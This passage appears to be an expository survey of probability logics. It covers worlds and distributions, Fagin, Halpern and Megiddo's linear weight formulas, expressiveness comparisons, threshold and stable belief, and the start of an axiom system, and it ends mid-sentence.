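# Logics of Graded Belief: Probability Formulas from Fagin and Halpern to Beliefs in Arguments

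## What does it mean to put a degree of belief inside a formula?

A probability logic is a formal system that combines the rules of logic with the rules of probability. Logic studies which sentences follow from which, treating each sentence as true or false. Probability theory assigns events numbers between 0 and 1 and studies how the number for one event limits the number for another. Both apply when someone reasons from things they only partly believe. A person who is fairly sure of rain, and fairly sure that rain will make the bus late, has some reason to expect a late bus, and a probability logic gives a way to work out how much. The combination is as old as mathematical logic. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, point out that Augustus De Morgan and George Boole, writing in the mid-1800s, both mentioned probability in the subtitles of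 their books on logic.

Many of these systems attach numbers to sentences as labels. Logics of graded belief put the numbers inside the sentences, so "I believe in rain at least twice as strongly as in snow" becomes a formula that one can negate, combine with other formulas, prove or refute. The reasoning is still deductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) distinguishes probability logic, which studies what must follow from premises, from inductive logic. An inductive logician might study whether a thousand white swans make it likely that all swans are white.

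### Worlds and a distribution over them

The logic starts with atomic propositions, or atoms, which are simple statements with no logical structure. Let a be "it will rain tomorrow" and b be "the bus will be late". Combining atoms with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) gives propositional formulas. The arrow is the material conditional, so a → b is false only when a is true and b is false.

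A possible world is a complete assignment of true or false to every atom. Two atoms allow four worlds, and n atoms allow 2ⁿ. A belief distribution, written P, gives each world a non-negative number, with the numbers summing to 1. Suppose an agent spreads belief over the four worlds like this:

| World | a | b | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | true | true | 0.4 |
| a only | true | false | 0.3 |
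| b only | false | true | 0.2 |
| neither | false | false | 0.1 |

The probability of a formula is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which the formula is true. Rain, a, is true in the worlds "both" and "a only", so P(a) = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Similarly, P(b) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and P(a ∨ b) = 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. The conditional a → b is false only in the world "a only", so its probability is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

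Some authors assign numbers directly to formulas rather than to worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists their three conditions: no formula gets a negative number; every tautology, meaning a formula true in all worlds, gets 1; and when two formulas cannot both be true, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. With finitely many atoms, the two approaches give the same probabilities. For example, a is equivalent to (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b), whose halves cannot both be true, so the third condition gives P(a) = 0.4 + 0.3, as in the table.

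The formal systems leave open what a number such as 0.7 means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as compatible with all the common interpretations of probability. Someone modelling a machine that jumps at random between states will usually take the numbers as objective facts about the machine, while someone modelling several people will more naturally take them as those people's degrees of belief. Halpern, in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty* (online 2013), reads the distribution as an agent's subjective probability, so that a higher number means a stronger belief and probability 1 means certainty. From here on, P(a) = 0.7 likewise means that an agent believes a to degree 0.7.

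On this reading the uncertainty lies with the agent. In the actual world a is either true or false, and the agent does not know which. The agent can also be uncertain about something that has already happened. Hosni and Landes borrow the mathematician Émile Borel's example of a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at.

The agent is idealised, though. Equivalent formulas are true in the same worlds, so they always get the same degree of belief, even if proving them equivalent takes a long time. Real people often miss equivalences. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella, treats this as the same problem that arises in possible-worlds models of knowledge, where the agent automatically knows every consequence of what it knows. It seems best to think of P as the beliefs of someone who has already done all the propositional logic and is unsure only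 about the facts.

### Probability as a semantics

One way to combine logic with probability keeps the language unchanged but redefines a valid argument. In Hugues Leblanc's version, an argument is valid when every distribution that gives all the premises probability 1 also gives the conclusion probability 1. The valid arguments are then those of classical logic. If the premises all have probability 1, they are true in every world with nonzero probability. If the argument is classically valid, the conclusion is also true in those worlds, so it has probability 1 too. Conversely, if the premises are true and the conclusion is false in some world, the distribution that gives that world probability 1 is a counterexample under Leblanc's definition.

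Ernest Adams studied the case in which the premises are uncertain. The uncertainty of φ is defined as 1 − P(φ). Adams adopted Patrick Suppes's theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. In the example above, the premises a ∨ b and a → b have probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, so their uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.3. The conclusion b can therefore have an uncertainty of at most 0.4, which is its actual uncertainty, since P(b) = 0.6. For the argument from a and b to a ∧ b, the upper bound is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, while the conclusion's actual uncertainty is 0.6.

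The upper bound on a conclusion's uncertainty rises with each uncertain premise. A hundred premises, each believed to degree 0.99, guarantee nothing about their conjunction. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, one may believe to degree 0.99 that any given ticket will lose, but it is certain that not all the tickets will lose. This is Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, and it matters for any logic that turns high probability into plain belief.

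Leblanc and Adams both reason about P from outside the formal language. Their formulas are still ones like a and a ∨ b, and none of them expresses "the agent believes a more strongly than b". The logician has to say that in English.

### Why a probability is not a truth value

Hans Reichenbach and Leblanc proposed treating probabilities as truth values. On this view, 0 is false, 1 is true, and the numbers in between are intermediate degrees of truth, so probability logic is a many-valued logic. Alfred Tarski and Adams objected that probabilities do not behave as truth values should.

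In classical logic the truth value of a compound depends only on the truth values of its parts. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the value of a ∧ b is the smaller of the values of a and b, and no further information is needed. Probability has no such table. Start from the running example and take 0.2 away from each of the worlds "a only" and "b only", then add 0.2 to each of "both" and "neither". The new distribution is 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0.3. P(a) is still 0.7 and P(b) is still 0.6, but P(a ∧ b) has gone from 0.4 to 0.6. Shift 0.1 in the opposite direction instead and the distribution becomes 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0, again with 0.7 for a and 0.6 for b, and now with 0.3 for the conjunction. Those two cases are the extremes. Maurice Fréchet gave the general limits in 1935: if P(a) = x and P(b) = y, then

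max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ P(a ∧ b) ≤ min(x, y).

An agent who reports only 0.7 and 0.6 has therefore left the conjunction open anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

Hosni and Landes also give a very short proof that no cleverer table could work. Suppose some function F always yielded P(φ ∧ ψ) from P(φ) and P(ψ). Take a formula θ with probability 1/2, so that ¬θ has probability 1/2 as well. Then F(1/2, 1/2) must be the probability of θ ∧ θ, which is 1/2. It must also be the probability of θ ∧ ¬θ, a contradiction, which is 0. So there is no such F. (Negation alone causes no difficulty, since P(¬φ) is always 1 − P(φ).)

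Degrees of truth and degrees of belief measure different things. A cup of tea may be hot to degree 0.7, meaning that "hot" describes it fairly well, and one can be certain of this. A coin hidden under a hand has landed either heads or tails, and a degree of 0.5 for heads measures only how strongly an onlooker believes it. Many-valued logics are for cases like the tea. Hosni and Landes regard the two kinds of degree as largely independent dimensions, both of which a single system may have to handle.

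The objection does less damage to the mathematics than one might expect, because an author can talk of "truth values" without computing them from the values of a sentence's parts. In *Probabilistic Logic*, Nilsson (1986) calls the probability of a sentence its truth value, but he calculates it by adding up the probabilities of the worlds in which the sentence is true. Within each world, every sentence is either true or false. Tarski and Adams's objection therefore applies to calling the result a truth value, not to how he calculates it.

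### Probability in the language

The remaining option is to let formulas mention probabilities. The language has a probability term p(φ) for each propositional formula φ, which denotes the number P(φ), and inequalities are built from these terms. For the agent in the table, p(a) ≥ 0.7 is true and p(a) ≥ 2p(b) is false.

There are now two kinds of formula. The truth of a propositional formula such as a depends on the world, while the truth of an inequality such as p(a) ≥ 0.7 depends on the probability distribution. The inequality is still either true or false, not "70 per cent true". Ordinary logic therefore applies twice, once to the propositional formulas inside the brackets of p(…) and once to the inequalities outside them. The lack of a truth table for probabilities is no longer an obstacle, because p(a ∧ b) is a term with its own value that need not be calculated from p(a) and p(b).

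The two levels also let us state differences that English tends to blur. The agent believes a ∨ b to degree 0.9, so p(a ∨ b) ≥ 0.9 is true, but p(a) ≥ 0.9 ∨ p(b) ≥ 0.9 is false because neither atom reaches 0.9 alone. The agent can be confident that one of two things will happen without favouring either. Likewise, ¬(p(a) ≥ 0.8) means that belief in rain falls short of 0.8, which is true here, while p(¬a) ≥ 0.8 means that the agent strongly expects a dry day, which is false. When the numbers are attached from outside, as in Adams's work, no formula expresses either half of these contrasts. The main language of this kind consists of linear weight formulas, which are Boolean combinations of inequalities between a weighted sum of probability terms and a number.

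### From "probably" to arithmetic

*The modal "probably"* (Hamblin, 1959) was one of the earliest steps toward such languages. It added a single operator, read as "probably". On the most direct interpretation, "probably φ" is true when P(φ) reaches some threshold above one half. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent in the table holds that a is probable and that b is probable, but not that a ∧ b is probable, because its probability is only 0.4. The standard semantics for the operators that logicians usually study, such as "necessarily", checks whether a formula is true in every accessible world. This semantics always allows one to infer the conjunction from its two parts, so it cannot accommodate "probably".

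A threshold cannot rank two improbable things. Krister Segerberg in 1971 and Peter Gärdenfors in 1975 gave logics for a comparative operator instead, read as "φ is at least as probable as ψ". Comparison recovers some absolute statements: φ has probability 1 if it is at least as probable as a tautology, and at least 1/2 if it is at least as probable as its own negation. The hard part was to find the laws. Delgrande, Renne and Sack (2019), in *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*, tell the story. Bruno de Finetti had conjectured that a few natural conditions were enough, among them that the ordering is transitive, that any two formulas are comparable, and that adding the same incompatible alternative to both sides of a comparison leaves it unchanged. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found an ordering over five worlds that obeys every one of de Finetti's conditions and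 fits no distribution at all. Call the worlds v, w, x, y and z. Four of the comparisons in the ordering are enough to cause the trouble:

- x is less probable than v and w together;
- v and z together are less probable than w and x together;
- w and y together are less probable than v and x together;
- v, w and x together are less probable than y and z together.

The four less probable sides have the same sum as the four more probable ones, because each total contains v, w and x twice and y and z once. But any distribution that fitted the ordering would make the first sum smaller than the second, so no distribution fits it. Segerberg and Gärdenfors added a condition that rules out such cases, but it takes infinitely many axiom schemes to state, and Segerberg called it "formidable".

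Comparisons also don't capture proportions. One agent might give 0.60 to rain, 0.31 to snow and 0.09 to neither, while another gives 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. They rank every pair of events the same way, but only the second believes in rain at least twice as strongly as in snow. A language needs some arithmetic to distinguish the two agents.

Nilsson came to the subject from artificial intelligence. Expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules supplied by specialists, had to handle uncertain rules, and many used methods that Nilsson thought had little theoretical justification. Nilsson's proposal starts with the sentences of interest, lists every combination of truth values they might have, and discards the inconsistent ones. For example, the sentences a, a → b and b have eight combinations, of which four are consistent. A probability distribution over the consistent combinations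 fixes the probability of each sentence, which gives a clear semantics. The inference problem is to compute bounds on the probability of one sentence from given probabilities for others. However, the sentences themselves still could not mention probabilities.

In *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1988) put probabilities inside formulas. Their language can express that an event has a probability below 1/3, or that one event is at least twice as probable as another. They describe the basic case as essentially a formalisation of the propositional part of Nilsson's logic. They add two things Nilsson had not provided, a complete set of axioms and a proof that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic. They also treat the case in which some events have no definite probability. The full journal version appeared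 in 1990.

Arithmetic with probability terms predates the 1988 paper. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, trace a language with both sums and products of such terms back to Dana Scott and Peter Krauss in 1966. The 1988 paper's main language is more limited. It allows sums with fixed coefficients but not products of probability terms, which is a good part of why reasoning in it stays manageable.

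That language describes one distribution and does not allow a probability formula inside a probability term, so it cannot express "I doubt that she thinks rain is likely." Halpern says the omission was meant to keep the presentation simple and was not due to any technical difficulty. Fagin and Halpern lifted the restriction in a companion paper of the same year, whose journal version is Fagin and Halpern (1994), *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*. The language in that paper covers several agents, each with its own degrees of belief, includes an operator for what an agent knows, and allows formulas to be nested to any depth.

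## What can the language say, and when is one of its formulas true?

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo build their formulas in layers, and each layer uses only what the layers below it supply.

### Building a formula

The bottom layer consists of the propositional formulas, such as a, ¬b and a ∧ b. Above it are their probability terms. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo write w(φ), for the "weight" of φ, where p(φ) stands here. Multiplying probability terms by fixed numbers and adding the results gives a weighted sum, and comparing a weighted sum with a number gives an inequality:

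c₁p(φ₁) + c₂p(φ₂) + … + cₖp(φₖ) ≥ d.

The top layer joins such inequalities with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". The results are the linear weight formulas.

The layering excludes a ∧ (p(b) ≥ 0.5) from the language because this string joins a claim about the weather to a claim about someone's beliefs. The ban on nesting excludes p(p(a) ≥ 0.5) ≥ 0.9, and the ban on products excludes p(a)p(b) ≥ 0.4.

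The original language uses integer coefficients, while Pacuit and Sack (2009), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, use fractions. The choice is only a matter of convenience, since multiplying through by the denominators turns p(a) ≥ 0.7 into 10p(a) ≥ 7. Irrational coefficients would make the language more expressive, but the discussion below leaves them out.

The language needs only the comparison ≥, and the others are abbreviations. In the table, t stands for any weighted sum, and −t is the same sum with the sign of every coefficient reversed.

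| Abbreviation | Full formula |
|---|---|
| t ≤ d | −t ≥ −d |
| t < d | ¬(t ≥ d) |
| t > d | ¬(−t ≥ −d) |
| t = d | (t ≥ d) ∧ (−t ≥ −d) |
| p(φ) ≥ p(ψ) | p(φ) − p(ψ) ≥ 0 |

"I believe in rain at least twice as strongly as in snow" becomes p(rain) − 2p(snow) ≥ 0.

### When a formula is true

The general definition of truth uses a structure M with four parts. There is a set of states, a collection of measurable sets of states, a probability measure μ that gives each measurable set a number, and an assignment that fixes which atoms are true at each state. Write ⟦φ⟧ for the set of states at which φ is true. Three clauses then settle every linear weight formula:

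- M satisfies c₁p(φ₁) + … + cₖp(φₖ) ≥ d exactly when c₁μ(⟦φ₁⟧) + … + cₖμ(⟦φₖ⟧) ≥ d;
- M satisfies ¬f exactly when M does not satisfy f;
- M satisfies f ∧ g exactly when M satisfies both f and g.

The clauses for "or" and "if … then" follow, because negation and conjunction suffice to define both.

The first clause presupposes that ⟦φ⟧ is measurable. If this holds for the atoms, it holds for all propositional formulas, because the measurable sets are closed under complements and unions. But it can fail even with two worlds. In an example from Delgrande and colleagues, only the empty set and the whole set are measurable, so the agent has no degree of belief in a proposition true at just one of the worlds. From here on, we assume that every ⟦φ⟧ is measurable.

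A structure may have infinitely many states, but the truth value of a linear weight formula in a and b depends on only four numbers: the measures of the sets of states where both are true, only a is true, only b is true, and neither is true. These numbers form a belief distribution over the four possible worlds, so it is enough to ask which distributions satisfy a formula. A formula is satisfiable if at least one distribution satisfies it and valid if all of them do.

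The agent from the rain-and-bus example gives 0.4 to "both", 0.3 to "a only", 0.2 to "b only" and 0.1 to "neither".

| Formula | Calculation | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| p(a) + p(b) ≥ 1.4 | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | false |
| 3p(a ∧ b) − 2p(b) ≥ 0 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 | true |
| ¬(p(b) ≥ 0.65) | 0.6 is below 0.65 | true |
| p(¬b) ≥ 0.65 | 0.4 is below 0.65 | false |
| p(a) ≥ 0.8 → p(b) ≥ 0.9 | 0.7 is below 0.8 | true |

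The sum in the first row exceeds 1 because it counts the world "both" twice. This is allowed, since a weighted sum need not be a probability. The last row is true only because its "if" part is false, so it doesn't show how the agent's belief in b would change if belief in a rose to 0.8.

The third and fourth rows make the same distinction for the bus that was made earlier for rain. In general, ¬(p(φ) ≥ q) is equivalent to p(¬φ) > 1 − q, which for a high q is a much weaker claim than p(¬φ) ≥ q. For example, an agent whose belief in φ lies strictly between 0.35 and 0.65 believes neither φ nor ¬φ to degree at least 0.65. When q is one half or less, however, every agent believes at least one of φ and ¬φ to degree at least q.

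The syntax does not determine this interpretation. In *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, Halpern and Pucella keep the syntax and change the first clause. Their example is a bag of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. They model it with a set of probability measures, one for each possible proportion, and let the term for φ denote the highest probability that any measure in the set gives to φ. The term for "blue" then denotes 0.7 and the term for "not blue" denotes 1, which add up to 1.7. The formula p(φ) + p(¬φ) = 1 is valid on the ordinary reading because a single probability measure interprets both terms.

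### The shape of a set of satisfying distributions

On the ordinary reading, a formula is a partial description that can fit many complete states of belief. In the marble example, each state is a distribution over the three colours. These distributions form a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of red, of blue and of yellow. The formula p(red) = 0.3 is true at every point on a line segment across the triangle, parallel to the side that joins blue to yellow. Blue has probability 0.7 at one end of the segment and 0 at the other.

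The formula p(blue) ≥ 2p(yellow) is true in the part of the triangle that contains the blue corner and is bounded by the line from the red corner to the point one third of the way from blue to yellow. Its conjunction with p(red) = 0.3 is true on the part of the segment where blue has probability at least 7/15.

With the two atoms a and b there are four worlds, so the triangle becomes a tetrahedron. Logicians call the general shape, for any number of worlds, a simplex. Pacuit and Sack prove the lemma that makes the picture exact: every inequality is equivalent to one whose probability terms concern single worlds. For example, p(a) − p(b) ≥ 0 expands to

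P(both) + P(a only) − P(both) − P(b only) ≥ 0,

and "both" cancels, leaving P(a only) ≥ P(b only). The boundary is a plane through the corners "both" and "neither" and the midpoint of the opposite edge. The running example, with 0.3 against 0.2, lies on the side where the formula is true.

A negation is true everywhere in the simplex outside the region of the formula it negates. A conjunction is true in the overlap of its two parts' regions, and a disjunction is true in the union of its two parts' regions. Every formula is equivalent to a disjunction of conjunctions of inequalities and negated inequalities. Each of these conjunctions describes a flat-sided piece of the simplex, which may lack some of its faces because a negated ≥ is a strict <. Pacuit and Sack write each piece as a system of linear inequalities, adding the conditions that no world has a negative probability and that the probabilities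 sum to 1. The formula is satisfiable when at least one of these systems has a solution.

Each piece is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its points. If two people's distributions both satisfy a conjunction of inequalities, so does the average of the two. A disjunction can lack this property. Suppose two people agree that red has probability 0.3, but one gives 0.65 to blue and the other gives 0.65 to yellow. Both satisfy p(blue) ≥ 0.6 ∨ p(yellow) ≥ 0.6, but their average doesn't, because it gives only 0.35 to blue and 0.35 to yellow.

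One formula entails another when the first formula's region lies inside the second's. For example, the region for p(a) ≥ 0.7 ∧ p(b) ≥ 0.6 lies inside the region for p(a ∧ b) ≥ 0.3, because Fréchet's lower bound gives p(a ∧ b) ≥ p(a) + p(b) − 1.

### Thresholds, comparisons and sums

Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same distributions satisfy them. One probabilistic language is at least as expressive as another if it has an equivalent for every formula of the other. The following table gives, for each of four languages, a formula it contains and one for which it has no equivalent.

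| The language allows | A formula it contains | A formula it cannot match |
|---|---|---|
| thresholds | p(a) ≥ 0.7 | p(a) ≥ p(b) |
| comparisons | p(a) ≥ p(b) | p(a) ≥ 0.7 |
| weighted sums | p(a) − 2p(b) ≥ 0 | p(a ∧ b) = p(a)p(b) |
| sums and products | p(a ∧ b) = p(a)p(b) | p(p(a) ≥ 0.5) ≥ 0.9 |

A language of thresholds has only inequalities of the form p(φ) ≥ q. It can also express upper limits, because p(φ) ≤ q amounts to p(¬φ) ≥ 1 − q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two results about this language by Lorenz Demey and Joshua Sack. First, if two models agree on all threshold formulas, they also agree on all formulas with sums. This is because two distributions that differ must give some formula different probabilities, and a threshold formula with q between those probabilities is true in only one of the models. Second, no single threshold formula is equivalent to p(a)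 ≥ p(b).

A pair of distributions shows why the second result holds. Let the first give 0.33 to "both", 0.22 to "a only", 0.22 to "b only" and 0.23 to "neither". For the second, move 0.01 from "a only" to "b only". Under the first distribution a and b both have probability 0.55, so p(a) ≥ p(b) is true. Under the second they have 0.54 and 0.56, so it is false. No propositional formula in a and b has a probability that crosses a multiple of one tenth in the move, so a threshold formula whose numbers are all tenths has the same truth value under both distributions. Finer thresholds do not help, because any one formula contains only finitely many numbers, and some pair of distributions that disagree on p(a) ≥ p(b) will be close enough together that no probability crosses any of those numbers. The threshold language can express the comparison only with an infinite list of formulas, such as p(b)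 ≥ q → p(a) ≥ q for every fraction q.

Comparisons, in turn, cannot capture some differences that thresholds can. The two agents from the rain-and-snow example rank all events the same way, so every comparison has the same truth value for both. But one gives rain a probability of 0.60 and the other 0.62, so the threshold formula p(rain) ≥ 0.61 is false for the first and true for the second. Neither language can therefore express everything the other can.

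Weighted sums cover both. They also let us state general laws of probability in a single formula, such as additivity, p(φ ∧ ψ) + p(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = p(φ). Without sums, we can only write instances of the law for chosen numbers, such as "if p(φ ∧ ψ) = 0.4 and p(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = 0.3, then p(φ) = 0.7".

Does a language need numerals to have this power? Delgrande and colleagues show that it does not. They let the comparison sign stand between finite sequences of formulas, so that

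a ⊕ a ≼ b ⊕ b ⊕ b

means that the probabilities on the left have a sum no greater than the sum on the right, or 2P(a) ≤ 3P(b). Repetition does the work of a whole-number coefficient, and a negative coefficient moves its formula to the other side. Copies of a tautology, each with probability 1, do the work of numbers standing alone. To express p(a) ≥ 0.7, one writes seven copies of a tautology on the left and ten copies of a on the right. Over structures with finitely many worlds, all of whose subsets are measurable, the unnested part of this language matches the language of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo exactly.

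Formulas can be much longer in the sequence notation. The threshold 0.701 takes three decimal digits in ordinary notation, but 701 copies of a tautology and 1,000 copies of *a* in the sequence notation. Delgrande and colleagues still call their approach qualitative, since its formulas and axioms contain no numbers or arithmetic. That fairly describes how the proofs look, but it is less helpful as a description of what the formulas can express, because both notations can define the same sets of distributions. Ibeling and colleagues propose instead to distinguish languages that at most add probabilities from languages that also multiply them.

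Fuzzy logic is a third route to the same expressive power. Kozhemiachenko et al. (2026) cite a proof by Baldi and colleagues that propositional fuzzy probabilistic logics are exactly as expressive as the logics of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo. In a typical fuzzy logic of this kind, the statement "φ is probable" has a degree of truth equal to P(φ), and many-valued connectives combine such statements. Tarski and Adams's objection does not apply, because the degree of "a ∧ b is probable" is P(a ∧ b), which is not computed from the degrees of "a is probable" and "b is probable".

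### Conditional belief and independence

The conditional probability of b given a, written P(b | a), is P(a ∧ b) divided by P(a). It measures how strongly the agent believes b, supposing a. In the running example it is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. It differs from the probability of the material conditional a → b, which is 0.7, because a → b is also true in every world where it does not rain.

The language has no division, but a comparison with a fixed number needs none. To express that P(b | a) is at least 0.5, multiply both sides by P(a):

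p(a ∧ b) − 0.5p(a) ≥ 0.

The second formula in the table of examples, 3p(a ∧ b) − 2p(b) ≥ 0, likewise means that a has probability at least 2/3 given b. Here P(a | b) = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so the formula is true, with its left side equal to 0.

If an agent is certain that a is false, the rewritten inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true whatever the threshold. An equation rewritten the same way would be true for every value, so the conditional probability of b given a would be both 0.2 and 0.9. To avoid this, van Eijck and Schwarzentruber define "the probability of φ given ψ is q" as the conjunction p(ψ) > 0 ∧ q·p(ψ) = p(φ ∧ ψ), which is false when ψ has probability 0. Other authors treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division.

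The rewriting works because one side of the comparison is a known number. Suppose one wants to express that the bus is more likely to be late given rain than given no rain, without giving either probability. Clearing the denominators in P(b | a) > P(b | ¬a) produces

P(a ∧ b)P(¬a) > P(¬a ∧ b)P(a),

and both sides now multiply one unknown probability by another. No linear weight formula is equivalent to this.

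Independence is the standard case. Two propositions are independent when P(a ∧ b) = P(a)P(b), so that learning one leaves belief in the other where it was. In the running example the product is 0.42 and P(a ∧ b) is 0.4, so rain slightly lowers the agent's belief in a late bus, from 0.6 to about 0.57. The geometry shows why linear formulas cannot define independence. In terms of worlds, the condition is equivalent to

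P(both)P(neither) = P(a only)P(b only),

which describes a curved surface, shaped like a saddle, inside the tetrahedron. A linear weight formula picks out finitely many flat-sided pieces. The saddle contains straight lines but no flat patch, so no finite collection of such pieces can make it up. If one of the probabilities is known, the obstacle disappears: given that P(a) = 0.7, independence is just p(a ∧ b) = 0.7p(b).

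Ranking events by probability doesn't determine whether they are independent either. Ibeling and colleagues give two distributions over "both", "a only", "b only" and "neither". In units of 1/36, the first is 25, 5, 5, 1 and the second is 27, 4, 4, 1. The two distributions rank all events the same way, but a and b are independent only under the first.

Formulas with products can also require irrational probabilities. A satisfiable linear weight formula with rational coefficients always has a satisfying distribution whose probabilities are all rational. But suppose, as in the same paper, that a ∧ b is as probable as its negation and that the probability of a given b equals the probability of b. The first condition gives P(a ∧ b) = 1/2. The second gives P(a ∧ b) = P(b)², so P(b) must be 1/√2.

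A language that compares conditional probabilities can express these two conditions, but it does not include the linear language. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) states that the two are incomparable. An example in Ibeling and colleagues divides belief among three mutually exclusive events, first as 0.15, 0.20 and 0.65 and then as 0.12, 0.19 and 0.69. All comparisons between conditional probabilities come out the same, so the conditional language cannot distinguish the two distributions, whereas a linear formula can do so by requiring the first event to have a probability of at least 0.13. A language with both sums and products includes the two others, though reasoning in it appears to be harder.

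### Belief as high probability

People often say they believe something without giving a degree. The obvious way to express this in the language is to define "the agent believes φ", written Bφ, as p(φ) > 0.5. This is equivalent to p(φ) > p(¬φ), which van Eijck and Renne call betting belief in *Update, Probability, Knowledge and Belief*.

Under betting belief, as with Hamblin's "probably", an agent can believe two formulas without believing their conjunction. The agent in the running example believes a and believes b, but does not believe a ∧ b. It also believes ¬(a ∧ b), which has probability 0.6. The three beliefs a, b and ¬(a ∧ b) cannot all be true, even though each is more likely true than false.

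Logicians call an operator B normal if, like "necessarily", it applies to every tautology, and B(φ → ψ) and Bφ together imply Bψ. Threshold belief does not meet the second condition. The agent believes a and also believes a → (a ∧ b), which is equivalent to a → b and has probability 0.7, but does not believe a ∧ b.

The survey by Delgrande and colleagues lists three laws that still hold for thresholds of this kind: the agent believes every tautology, never believes both φ and ¬φ, and believes whatever follows from any single belief. An inference can fail only when it draws on several uncertain beliefs at once.

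Raising the threshold increases the number of beliefs that are guaranteed to be consistent with each other, but it does not guarantee that all of an agent's beliefs are. If belief requires a probability above r, then by Suppes's theorem the conjunction of at most 1/(1 − r) beliefs has positive probability, so those beliefs are consistent. With r = 0.5 this covers any two beliefs, and the example above shows three that are inconsistent. With r = 0.99 it covers any hundred. But in a version of Kyburg's lottery with a thousand tickets, each ticket will lose with probability 0.999, so the agent again has beliefs that cannot all be true. For every threshold below 1, a large enough lottery produces the same inconsistency.

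The degrees of belief are consistent, since some probability distribution satisfies the formula that gives each ticket the same chance of winning and gives probability 1 to there being exactly one winner. The inconsistency arises in the step from degrees to plain belief, so the replies focus on that step. Kyburg gave up the principle that someone who believes two things should believe their conjunction. One could instead require probability 1 for belief, which gives a normal modal operator, but then hardly anyone would count as believing that the bus will come.

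In a 2017 book, Hannes Leitgeb sets out a theory meant to keep belief closed under conjunction and linked to high probability. A set X of worlds is stable if its probability stays above one half on the supposition of any proposition that has positive probability and is true in at least one world in X. The agent believes whatever is true in every world of a chosen stable set. These beliefs are closed under conjunction because if two propositions are true in every world of the set, so is their conjunction.

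There is an easy test when every world has positive probability. The most damaging supposition rules out all of X except one world and leaves everything outside X in play. So X is stable exactly when each world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside it put together. For the running example:

- The set containing only "both" fails, with 0.4 inside against 0.6 outside.
- Adding "a only" gives a tie, 0.3 against 0.3, which is not enough.
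- Adding "b only" as well succeeds, with 0.2 against 0.1.

Apart from the set of all worlds, this last set is the only stable one. The agent therefore believes a ∨ b but neither a nor b. This avoids the inconsistent trio but also gives up two beliefs that seemed reasonable. Linear weight formulas can express the test for stability, which here requires only that p(a ∧ b), p(a ∧ ¬b) and p(¬a ∧ b) each exceed p(¬a ∧ ¬b).

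This is still a kind of threshold rule, since the agent believes exactly the propositions at least as probable as the chosen stable set, here those with probability 0.9 or more. The distribution determines which thresholds are available, and a small change in it can make a much lower one available. If 0.01 moves from "b only" to "both", the set of rain worlds becomes stable, because its least probable world has probability 0.30 and the worlds outside it total 0.29. The agent can then believe in rain, and the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.71.

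The hundred-ticket lottery has one world for each ticket that could win, and each world has probability 0.01. Leaving out even one world produces a tie, so only the set of all worlds is stable. The agent therefore believes that some ticket will win but has no belief about whether any given ticket will lose, which avoids the paradox. If the agent instead distinguishes only two possibilities, that ticket 7 wins and that it loses, then losing has probability 0.99 and is stable on its own, so the agent may believe that ticket 7 will lose. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. This is a real drawback, because the holder of ticket 7 and the organiser of the draw can have the same evidence and probabilities, yet only the holder, who distinguishes two possibilities rather than a hundred, may believe that ticket 7 will lose.

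## Which principles are needed to prove everything that is valid?

A valid formula is true under every belief distribution. There are infinitely many distributions, so checking them one at a time cannot establish validity. An axiom system instead provides a way to prove formulas, using some formulas as axioms and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and its last line is called a theorem. The system is sound if all its theorems are valid, and complete if all valid formulas are theorems.

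### The axioms

The system of Fagin and colleagues has three parts, which *Reasoning about Expectation* (2014) describes as dealing with propositional reasoning, linear inequalities and likelihood.

For propositional reasoning, the axioms are all linear weight formulas that have the form of a tautology, such as p(a) ≥ 0.7 ∨ ¬(p(a) ≥ 0.7). The only inference rule is modus ponens, which allows g to be inferred from f and f → g.

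The axioms for linear inequalities are called Ineq. Any formula built from linear inequalities that is true for all real values of its unknowns, such as (x ≥ y ∧ y ≥ z) → x ≥ z, becomes an axiom when each unknown is replaced by a probability term, with the same term used wherever that unknown occurs.

The principles so far don't depend on what p(a) means, so they allow p(a) = 5. The probability axioms rule this value out. In the table, "true" stands for any propositional tautology.

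| Name | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Non-negativity | p(φ) ≥ 0 |
| Certainty of truth | p(true) = 1 |
| Additivity | p(φ ∧ ψ) + p(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = p(φ) |
| Equivalence | p(φ) = p(ψ), whenever φ ↔ ψ is a tautology |

The equivalence axiom is where the idealised agent enters the proof system.

Ineq may look like cheating, since it takes in a whole branch of arithmetic at one stroke. It does no harm to the idea of a checkable proof, because there are mechanical tests for whether a formula about linear inequalities is true for all real numbers. One can also replace it with a list of explicit axioms, and Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo supplied such a list. Ibeling and colleagues give another for a language without negative coefficients. Apart from rules for reordering sums and dropping zeros, it needs only two principles about inequalities between sums:

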